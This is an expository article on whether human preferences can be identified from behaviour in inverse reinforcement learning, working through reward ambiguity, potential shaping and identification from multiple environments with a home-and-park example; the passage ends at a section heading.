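# Can human preferences be identified from behaviour? Inverse reinforcement learning, theory of mind and shared context

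## Preferences, behaviour and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer assumes that a person's actions over time serve some set of preferences, and tries to infer them. The name comes from machine learning, where researchers use the technique to train robots and driving systems from demonstrations. Economists and control theorists worked on versions of the problem earlier, and psychologists study how people solve it every day when they guess what others want.

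Even a complete and accurate record of how a person acts, and how often, in every situation that their surroundings can produce would not generally be enough to determine what the person wants. How much an observer can infer from the record depends on what they are prepared to assume about the person, and a small amount of mathematics can show what each assumption lets them infer.

### From preferences to behaviour

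The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of choices made in sequence. At each step the person is in a *state* $s$ and picks an *action* $a$. The *dynamics* $T$ give the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. The *reward function* $r$ represents what the person wants by assigning a number $r(s,a)$ to each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next step's value. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state and is the formal version of the complete record.

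For example, suppose a person is either at home or in the park and can stay or move at each step. Both actions always succeed. Each step at home gives a reward of 0 and each step in the park gives a reward of 1, whichever action the person takes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Someone who always took the best action would walk to the park and never leave. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a perfect maximiser of this kind typically uses a single action in each state, which makes for uninformative data: the observer learns which action came out on top and nothing about the margin. Real people are also less regular than that. Most work therefore assumes the *softmax choice rule*, on which better actions are more likely but not certain:

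$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how much randomness there is. The long-run value adds the reward of the current step to the discounted value $V$ of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

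The expression for $V$ is a smoothed maximum. It measures how good it is to stand in a state with the choice still open.

At a temperature of 1, these equations determine how often the person in the example chooses the park. The person has the same options in both places, so the values of the two places differ only by the current step's reward, and $V(\text{park})-V(\text{home})=1$. (The values are about 13.4 and 12.4, but only the gap affects the choice.) This advantage comes one step after the action and is discounted, so an action that leads to the park has a long-run value $0.9\times 1=0.9$ higher than one that leads home. The softmax rule turns a gap of 0.9 into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.71, so the person chooses the park about 71 per cent of the time from either place. This figure would exceed 99.9 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 and fall to 52 per cent at a temperature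 of 10.

Two research traditions use the same formula but interpret the other 29 per cent differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that econometricians assume the person always chooses the best action given passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a phone call from a friend. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often treat the randomness as error, or as a preference for keeping behaviour varied. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from the record whether the 29 per cent consists of mistakes or of times when the person had good reasons to be at home.

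### What it means to identify a preference

Calculating the policy from the reward is the forward problem. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, use the same terms for models of people. A forward model predicts actions from beliefs and desires, and an inverse model infers beliefs and desires from actions.

In the home-and-park world, the observer sees the person choose the park 71 per cent of the time. Taking the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.71/0.29)$, gives 0.9, the gap between the long-run values of the two actions. To infer that a step in the park is worth 1 more than a step at home, the observer must also know that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that the temperature is 1, that trips always succeed, and that the reward depends only on where the person is. None of these facts is in the record of choices. If the temperature were 2, for example, the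 same 71 per cent would mean that a step in the park was worth 2 more than a step at home.

In statistics, a parameter is *identifiable* if the map from the parameter to the distribution of the data is injective, meaning that two different parameter values never produce the same distribution. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from this standard definition. In inverse reinforcement learning, the parameter is the reward, possibly along with other things, and the data are the person's choices. Two hypotheses that predict the same distribution of data are *observationally equivalent*, and no amount of such data can separate them.

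Identification can fail only partly. Suppose a café's receipts show only the total for a coffee and a bun. The receipts fix the sum of the two prices and rule out any coffee price above the total, but even a thousand identical receipts don't determine the price of the coffee. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) allow for such cases by defining a function of the parameters as identifiable if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses. A reward function can likewise be *partially identifiable*, when the data narrow it to a set of candidates. Some questions about the person may then have the same answer for every candidate.

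Identifiability is separate from having enough data. Someone who watches 100 of the person's choices will typically misjudge the 71 per cent by four or five percentage points, and after 10,000 choices by less than half a point. Cao and colleagues show that if the person keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which they take an action converges to the true probability. More observation reduces this error, but it doesn't help identify the café customer's preferences. An identifiable quantity may still be impractical to estimate, and proving that it is identifiable doesn't show how much a different design or more data would help. In the simulations of *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), one parameter of a choice model was identifiable, but a change of design that kept the number of choices constant narrowed the uncertainty around it by less than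 1 per cent. For another parameter, doubling one block of choices cut the typical error by 27 per cent.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists studied this question first. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. In its basic form, this idea of revealed preference concerns single choices with immediate results. Control theory provided a version for behaviour that unfolds over time when, as Cao and colleagues recount, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the costs it minimises.

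In the 1980s, economists took up the dynamic case in structural econometrics, which tries to infer the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour instead of only summarising the behaviour. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 statistical model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, which produced the softmax rule in the form given above.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named it inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) defined the task as finding the reward that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of its environment if available (reported in Ruiz-Serra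 and Harré, 2023, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*). Under this definition, the observer needs records of behaviour from more than one setting and may also need to know what the agent could perceive.

Two years later, Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. The set includes, for instance, any reward that is the same everywhere, because such a reward makes every action equally good. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, and often a useful one, but the other candidates fit the data equally well. Later methods use other rules to choose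 a reward, with considerable success. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Why the reward matters beyond prediction

An observer who only wants to copy someone in familiar surroundings can use the person's policy without knowing their preferences. Preferences matter when the surroundings change. Suppose roadworks now make nine out of ten trips between home and the park fail, in both directions. The observer can't predict what the person will do from the old policy alone, but can predict it from the reward by redoing the forward calculation with the new dynamics. The park's advantage over home rises from 1 to 5.3, because someone who is there will probably stay there, but attempts to reach it seldom succeed. These two effects work in opposite directions,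 and the person sets out from home about 62 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent.

Economists want preferences for this reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They also describe how this approach can fail. A self-driving car might learn a reward from city traffic that confuses what drivers want with how city traffic happens to behave. The car would drive well in the city but badly in the countryside, even though its reward fitted the city data perfectly.

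Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, has the same need in a more extreme form. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans note that Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values. The proposal eventually extends to systems far more powerful than any person and with a far wider scope of action. Such a system would often face situations where there is no human behaviour to copy. Any inferred preference it acts on has to be correct in those situations too, and predicting people successfully is weak evidence that it is. Their example is someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly, but giving that person more boring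 tasks would be a poor way to help them.

### Reward, beliefs and planner

The boring-task model is wrong about the reward, but an observer can also be wrong about what a person believes or how reliably they act on their preferences. Suppose the person in the example stays at home all week. They may not care for the park, they may love it but wrongly believe it is shut, or they may love it, know it is open, and put off going every morning until it is too late. The behaviour is the same in each case, but what would help the person is quite different.

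These explanations correspond to three unknowns. The reward is what the person wants. Their beliefs are what they take the dynamics and current state to be, which may be wrong. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including biases and mistakes. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) states that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without assumptions about how the two are related. The softmax rule is one such assumption. It gives every action some probability, but it treats mistakes as noise and assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. Human errors, however, are often systematic. A habit of procrastination, for example, does not average out over a longer record. Ho and Griffiths recall that psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented since the 1970s how people's decisions depart from the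 rational model. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, even a complete policy fits many quite different pairings of planner and reward.

People face all three unknowns whenever they try to understand each other, and they usually manage. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* traces the term to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee has this ability. The concept closely matches the formalism. Ruiz-Serra and Harré pair desires with the reward and beliefs with the dynamics, and they interpret the temperature as the degree of rationality that the observer attributes to the person. Ho and Griffiths describe theory of mind as inference about hidden variables, which Bayesian models make exact, though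 some philosophers and psychologists doubt that everyday understanding depends on this kind of inference. Whether or not they rely on such inference, people reach conclusions quickly from a handful of observations, even though mathematically an unlimited record of behaviour can leave the question open. Ho and Griffiths credit a large base of background knowledge that people bring from outside the observed behaviour.

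Even without most of these difficulties, behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. Suppose a person has correct beliefs and chooses by the softmax rule at a temperature of 1, and the observer knows both facts, the discount factor and the complete policy. Only the reward is then unknown, but potential shaping, a change to the reward built from any function of the state, leaves every choice probability unchanged.

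## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The ambiguity is greatest when the person never makes a mistake. Suppose someone in the home-and-park world walks to the park at the first opportunity and stays there, and the reward depends only on where the person is, as Ng and Russell assumed in part of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. This behaviour is optimal whenever a step in the park is worth at least as much as a step at home. Rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for home fit what the person does, as do 1,000 and 0, or −3 and −4. Constant rewards, such as 0 and 0, fit too, and would also fit if the person had never left home.

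Rescaling the rewards doesn't change a perfect maximiser's behaviour, for a similar reason. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies every long-run value by five, so the best action stays the best. An observer therefore can't tell from the maximiser's behaviour whether it likes the park slightly or is obsessed with it.

Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. Cao and colleagues describe another trivial solution, which rewards whatever action the observer saw the person take and gives nothing for any other. If that reward is the same in every state, the observed behaviour earns the maximum at every step and is therefore optimal. An observer could write down such a reward for any behaviour, including pacing between home and park all day. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell combined their margin rule with an adjustable penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans*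 explains, favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Preferring sparse rewards is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but the preference isn't evidence about the person.

### Payments that cancel out

A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from work on reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to guide an artificial agent's learning. People who do this need to know which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that they can take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential, and add $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent goes from state $s$ to state $s'$, without changing the best behaviour.

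The first step then adds $\gamma h(s_1)-h(s_0)$. The second step, discounted once, adds $\gamma^2 h(s_2)-\gamma h(s_1)$, and its negative part cancels the positive part of the first. The same happens at every later step, so the additions over a whole lifetime come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big]=-h(s_0).$$

After the potential terms cancel, the remainder depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of plans from any given starting point is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no change to the reward preserves optimal behaviour in every environment except adding potential terms and positive rescaling.

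Within a single environment, more changes to the reward are compatible with the same behaviour. In the first example, the pair of rewards 0 and 0 is neither a rescaled nor a shaped version of 1 and 0, yet going to the park is optimal under either pair when trips always succeed. An observer of a perfect maximiser therefore can't detect some changes to the reward besides potential shaping.

### What softmax choices reveal

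People's behaviour reveals more about their rewards if they sometimes take the worse action. In the running example, where the temperature is known to be 1, the person chooses the park 71 per cent of the time. This would rise to 99 per cent if every reward were multiplied by five, and fall to 50 per cent if the reward were constant. The choice frequencies therefore reveal the scale of the rewards and rule out constant rewards. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping still produce the same behaviour, and a short derivation shows that no others do.

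At a temperature of 1, dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

The policy thus determines the differences between the long-run values of actions available in the same state, but not how the values of different states compare. This is because the person chooses what to do from where they already are, and never chooses between starting at home and starting in the park.

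Now suppose that some second reward $r'$ produces the same policy. Its long-run values $Q'$ must show the same differences within each state, so they can depart from $Q$ only by an amount that is the same for every action there. Call that amount $h(s)$ and write $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-h(s)$. Lowering all the values in a state by $h(s)$ also lowers their smoothed maximum by $h(s)$, so $V'(s)=V(s)-h(s)$. The reward of an action is its long-run value minus the discounted value of wherever it leads, which gives

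$$r'(s,a)=Q'(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V'(s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\mid s,a\big]-h(s).$$

Every reward that fits the policy therefore has this form. Conversely, every reward of this form fits the policy, whatever $h$ is, because the values $Q-h$ solve the equations for $r'$ and the common factor $\exp(-h(s))$ cancels in the softmax rule. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes out this second direction in full, including why the equations have only one solution, and credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of dynamic choice. Cao and colleagues later proved it in terms of inverse reinforcement learning. They showed that for any value function, exactly one reward matches both that function and the observed policy.

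Counting free numbers gives the same answer. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the reward has $|S||A|$ numbers, but the policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ free ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The difference is $|S|$, one number for each value of $h$. In the home-and-park world, the reward has four numbers and the policy has two free ones. One of the two missing numbers is harmless, because an $h$ that is the same in both places only adds a constant to every reward. The other is the difference between $h(\text{park})$ and $h(\text{home})$, which can change the whole account of what the person wants.

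### Three rewards for one record

If $h(\text{home})=0$ and $h(\text{park})=5$, the reward for staying at home is still 0, but the reward for moving to the park becomes $0+0.9\times5-0=4.5$. The reward for staying in the park becomes $1+4.5-5=0.5$, and the reward for moving home from there becomes $1+0-5=-4$.

These numbers could describe someone who lives uphill from the park. They enjoy the walk down, hate the climb back, and are only mildly pleased to be in the park. The original reward describes someone who likes being in the park and doesn't mind walking either way. A trip from home to the park and back is worth 0.9 to both. The person with the original reward gets nothing for setting out and then a discounted 1 in the park, while the person who hates the climb gets 4.5 for the walk down and loses a discounted 3.6 on the way up. Both choose the park 71 per cent of the time from either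 place.

A third reward can be constructed without any account of the person's motives. It is the logarithm of the observed probability of each action, $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. An action that the person takes 71 per cent of the time is then worth −0.34, and one that they take 29 per cent of the time is worth −1.24. This is the shaped reward for $h=V$, and it makes the value of every state exactly zero. Someone with this reward therefore has no reason to look ahead, and their choices follow the immediate payoffs.

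Rawat and Rust use this trivial estimator to show that a perfect fit proves little, but it also turns up in practice. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood when the candidate rewards are of this logarithmic kind. An algorithm that searches those candidates learns to imitate the person and only relabels the result as a preference. Cao and colleagues make the related complaint that many of the popular maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume the person is short-sighted.

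If the road is closed, a person who tries to move from home stays at home. Both actions then lead to the same place, so they can differ only in their immediate rewards. Under the original reward these are equal, and the person tries to move half the time. Under the hill-walker's reward, trying to move is worth 4.5 more than staying, so the person tries 99 per cent of the time. The logarithmic reward again gives 71 per cent, as it would under any dynamics, because every state keeps a value of zero. The three rewards also produce different behaviour under the earlier roadworks, where nine trips in ten fail, but the differences are smaller.

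| Reward | Home: stay | Home: move | Park: stay | Park: move | Tries to leave home, road open | Roadworks | Road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| Shaped | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 71% | 93% | 99% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The 99 per cent figure depends on adding the 4.5 whenever the person sets out, even if they never reach the park. Ng, Harada and Russell define shaping as a reward added for the transition from one state to another. On their definition a failed trip adds nothing here, and the shaped reward also gives 50 per cent. But the person in the record never made a failed trip, so the record doesn't show whether the 4.5 belongs to arriving or to setting out. An observer who allows rewards to depend on the outcome therefore has another unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation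 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate source of ambiguity. Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action doesn't change behaviour as long as the average stays the same, and the reward for an outcome that never occurs can be anything.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the point exact with a framework from the earlier paper by Skalse and colleagues. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data, such as the softmax policy for a given environment. Observationally equivalent rewards, for which $f$ gives the same data, form a set. The intended use is a function too. Call it $g$,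 and let it turn a reward into the answer the observer needs. The data are good enough for the use if

$$f(r_1)=f(r_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(r_1)=g(r_2)\qquad\text{for all } r_1, r_2.$$

In words, no set may contain two rewards that give different answers.

The three rewards in the table share a set when $f$ is the policy with the road open. Suppose an assistant wants to find the best plan for the person in the same surroundings, without the lapses in the person's own choices. All three rewards give the same plan, which is to go to the park and stay there, so the assistant can use whichever it learned. The condition fails if $g$ is behaviour with the road closed. Skalse and Abate prove the general version for the standard models of choice. The ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward is used in the environment it came from, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to another.

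A smaller change than a closed road can also reveal the difference between these rewards. Suppose someone offers the person at home a lift that puts them in the park instantly. The lift is worth $V(\text{park})-V(\text{home})$, which is 1 under the original reward, −4 under the shaped one and 0 under the logarithmic one. The hill-walker would refuse because they would miss the walk they enjoy. An observer who had predicted this person's movements correctly for years could still be wrong about whether the lift would make the person better off.

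Asking the person about the lift would help, because an honest answer depends on how they compare states that they never ordinarily choose between. Skalse and colleagues include such data in their framework by analysing people's comparisons between whole courses of events alongside demonstrations. They rank one data source above another if its sets of indistinguishable rewards fit inside the other's. They also prove that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source, so a tally of the person's weekly visits to the park can't reveal more than the full policy does, however an analyst processes it.

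An observer who has only the policy can still get a single reward by adding an assumption. Econometricians usually assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang explains that in John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, and the model included the cost of a new engine from the start. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction because it excludes no pattern of preferences between actions. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because the assumption never worsens the fit to the observed policy but can make a prediction badly wrong. Suppose the observer of the original person assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both places. The record then implies that moving to the park is worth 9 and moving home is worth −9. These rewards reproduce the 71 per cent exactly, but the observer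 would predict that on the closed road the person will try to leave more than 99.9 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the place does better for this person. Going and staying lead to different places, so any $h$ that differs between home and park would add different amounts to the two actions and break the assumption. The reward is therefore determined up to a constant, and the prediction for the closed road is the correct 50 per cent. The same assumption also predicts 50 per cent for the hill-walker, but the true figure is 99 per cent. The record is identical in the two cases, so the justification for the assumption has to come from outside the record.

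The alternative is to keep the whole set of candidate rewards and treat the choice among them as a separate decision. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that when these rewards lead to different policies in a new setting, and no further information is available, the observer needs an explicit criterion for choosing a policy.

Rawat and Rust cite work in econometrics showing that all the candidate rewards still agree on important classes of predictions. For example, suppose the person buys a television that makes each step at home worth 1 more. Home and park are now equally good under the original reward, so the person chooses each half the time. The other two rewards give the same prediction once the observer adds 1 to both of their entries for home. This works because the television changes the reward by a known amount and leaves the dynamics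 alone, so the potential terms still cancel. Closing the road changes the dynamics, so those terms no longer cancel. An observer who kept watching after the closure could therefore tell the three rewards apart by counting how often the person still tries to leave.

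## Recovering the reward from several environments

We can run a small experiment by counting how often the person still tries to leave home after the road closes. It works because the closure changes where actions lead but not what the person wants. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can run many such experiments by choosing the environments in which to watch someone.

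Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only how the observer writes the reward down. For a perfect maximiser whose reward depends only on the state, it covers the choice of scale and of an added constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. *Experimental* ambiguity remains when the environments used so far do not distinguish between two candidate rewards, and further environments can remove it. However, no experiment can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

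If the observer can set up any dynamics, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Suppose a perfect maximiser values home at 0, the park at 1 and a café somewhere in between. The observer offers a choice between staying in the café permanently and a coin toss that sends the person permanently to the park or home. Someone who picks the café values it at 0.5 or more, so the next experiment changes the odds to test 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, and ten experiments locate the café's value to within a thousandth. Observers of real people can seldom arrange such lotteries. For a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh prove that repeatedly picking the most informative one comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible selection.

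Softmax choices at a known temperature also reveal the reward's scale, so only an additive constant remains unknown. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough. If a softmax chooser has the same reward in both, and the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

### The open road and the closed road

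The home-and-park world allows a short proof. Suppose a second reward $r'$ fits the person's behaviour both with the road open and with it closed. On the open road, $r'$ must differ from $r$ by potential shaping with some function $h$. On the closed road it must also differ from $r$ by potential shaping, but possibly with another function $k$, because the long-run values are different there. Both expressions describe the same difference $r'-r$, so they must be equal for every action. For the two actions at home, with the open road on the left and the closed road on the right, this gives

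$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stay:}\quad 0.9\,h(\text{home})-h(\text{home}) &= 0.9\,k(\text{home})-k(\text{home})\\
\text{move:}\quad 0.9\,h(\text{park})-h(\text{home}) &= 0.9\,k(\text{home})-k(\text{home})
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand sides are equal because both actions leave the person at home when the road is closed. The left-hand sides must therefore be equal too, so $h(\text{park})=h(\text{home})$. This means $h$ is constant, and $r'$ differs from $r$ by the same amount everywhere.

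The observer can also calculate the reward directly. On the closed road, the log odds of trying to leave home equal the difference between the immediate rewards of moving and staying. On the open road, they equal that difference plus 0.9 times the value gap $V(\text{park})-V(\text{home})$. The original person tries to leave 50 per cent of the time when the road is closed and 71 per cent when it is open, so the log odds are 0 and 0.9, and the value gap is 1. For the hill-walker, the log odds are 4.5 and 0.9, so the gap is −4. Once the observer knows the gap, the policy determines the rest of the reward.

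In a larger world, the same argument gives $|S||A|$ equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, the values of $h$ and $k$. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if, in every solution, at least one of $h$ and $k$ is constant.

A unique solution may still be hard to find from real data. Suppose the road stays open but one trip in ten now fails. The equations again force $h$ to be constant, so in principle this environment identifies the reward as well as the closed road does. But the original person now sets out from home 70.9 per cent of the time and the hill-walker 71.9 per cent, compared with 50 and 99 per cent when the road was closed. The gap is now only one percentage point, and even after 10,000 choices the typical sampling error is nearly half a point. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of their result depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how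 little the solution changes when the observed frequencies are slightly off.

### Which environments are enough

An observer would like to know before starting whether two environments will do. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the definition into a test that a computer can run. Write $T^i_a$ for the table of transition probabilities of action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The two policies fix the reward up to a constant if and only if

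$$
\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.
$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. There are $2|S|$ unknowns, and the equations never determine one degree of freedom, the harmless constant, so the required rank is $2|S| - 1$. For the open and closed roads, the four-by-four matrix has rank 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 every time. The test needs accurate transition probabilities, since small errors in them can change the rank.

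Everyday surroundings have more structure than random ones, and some of that structure makes the reward impossible to identify. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the person can't influence. Adding 3 to the reward of every action on sunny days changes none of their choices, because nothing they do brings more sun. This remains true if the observer watches them in a rainy town and then in a dry one. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state contains such an *exogenous* variable, no number of environments identifies the reward, even up to a constant. The person's behaviour can show that they prefer the park when it is sunny, but not how much they like sunshine for its own sake, which would matter to anyone advising them on where to live.

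Changing only the discount factor can also work. If the original person discounted at 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would set out from home 62 per cent of the time, and the hill-walker would do so 92 per cent. Rolland and colleagues show that this kind of variation is enough only if the available actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. More precisely, the matrix formed by stacking the differences between one action's transition table and each of the others' must have rank $|S|-1$.

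A deadline can supply the variation within a single environment. Nothing follows the last step, so the person's choices there reveal the immediate rewards, and the original person and the hill-walker differ as they do on the closed road. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is enough for a softmax chooser whose actions have fully predictable results. Suppose the person can eventually get from any action in any state to any other. A sufficiently distant deadline then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop the person can make. An option to stay put satisfies this condition by itself because it is a loop of length one.

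To see why the condition matters, suppose the person had to move between home and the park at every step, by one of two paths. They would visit each place a fixed number of times before the deadline, so their choices could reveal which path they preferred but not which place. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to learn what a mouse values to build a maze where it can stand still. In another of their examples, every action leads to a completely random place, so a softmax chooser who strongly prefers one place behaves exactly like one who is indifferent between them all.

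Cao and colleagues extended the result to many environments with uncertain outcomes and to any known reward at the deadline. In ordinary life that reward is rarely known, because people usually care about what happens after a deadline, such as their last day in a job.

### Assuming part of the reward

An observer with only one environment can replace the second with an assumption. The econometricians' normalisation does this by treating the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, as known. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. At a temperature of 1, the softmax rule then gives

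$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)V(s').$$

Everything on the right is known except the values themselves, so the observer can solve for them and then work out the other rewards.

Suppose staying put is the anchor. Its true reward for the original person is 0 at home and 1 in the park, and with these rewards the equation gives the correct values, 12.4 for home and 13.4 for the park. If the observer assumes a reward of 0 in both places, the park's value drops to 3.4. An error of 1 in the reward becomes an error of 10 in the value because someone who stays in the park repeats the anchor action at every step, and the discounted errors add up. This error caused the failed closed-road prediction in the previous section. It would also lead the observer to conclude that a free lift to the park would leave the person worse off by 9, when it would leave them better off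 by 1.

An anchor is more credible when the action ends the decision problem. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction that set the reward of giving up on the story to zero and assumed no later rewards. This is plausible as a convention for measuring the value of the story, though readers who stop will do something else with their time. Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help. In an investment model that Rolland and colleagues tested, two environments were not enough to identify a firm's reward, but they identified it exactly when combined with the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

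van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise the anchor. They show that it is enough to know, in each state, the average reward over the actions of some reference policy. A separate dataset in which someone recorded the rewards could supply that average, which would make the anchor a measurement.

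### Predictions that survive

Some predictions need neither a second environment nor an anchor. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) stress that a model's counterfactuals (its predictions about changed circumstances) can be identified even when the model itself is not.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, equivalent rewards give the same ranking of plans from a given starting point and the same differences in value between them. For the person at home, going to the park and staying there is worth 9 more than staying at home for good under all three rewards from the previous section. Equivalent rewards also give the same predictions when an option is removed. If the person could walk or cycle and then sold the bicycle, the observer could predict their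 new behaviour without knowing which of the equivalent rewards was the true one.

An observer with only the open-road record can predict the effect of doubling every reward, but not the effect of doubling only the rewards for actions taken in the park. The first change makes both the original person and the hill-walker set out from home 86 per cent of the time. The second also gives 86 per cent for the original person, but 75 per cent for the hill-walker, whose enjoyment of the walk down stays the same while everything else doubles.

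Predicting behaviour under new dynamics usually requires more evidence, but the reward need not be fully identified as long as the remaining ambiguity does not affect the prediction. Rolland and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing the person in the third would not narrow the reward further. They tested this in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent. Because the wind is exogenous, the reward remained unidentified, but after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could predict the best behaviour under any other pattern. In the investment model, they predicted the firm's behaviour at a productivity volatility of 0.6 from its behaviour at 0.02 and 0.04.

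When the candidate rewards give different predictions, an observer can still report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* how to compute the tightest bounds that the data and the stated assumptions allow. On the closed road, for example, an observer who assumes only that the values of setting out and staying at home differ by at most 1 can predict that the person will try to leave between 27 and 73 per cent of the time. Without that assumption, the open-road record is consistent with any figure between 0 and 100 per cent.

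### Same reward, same rule, correct beliefs

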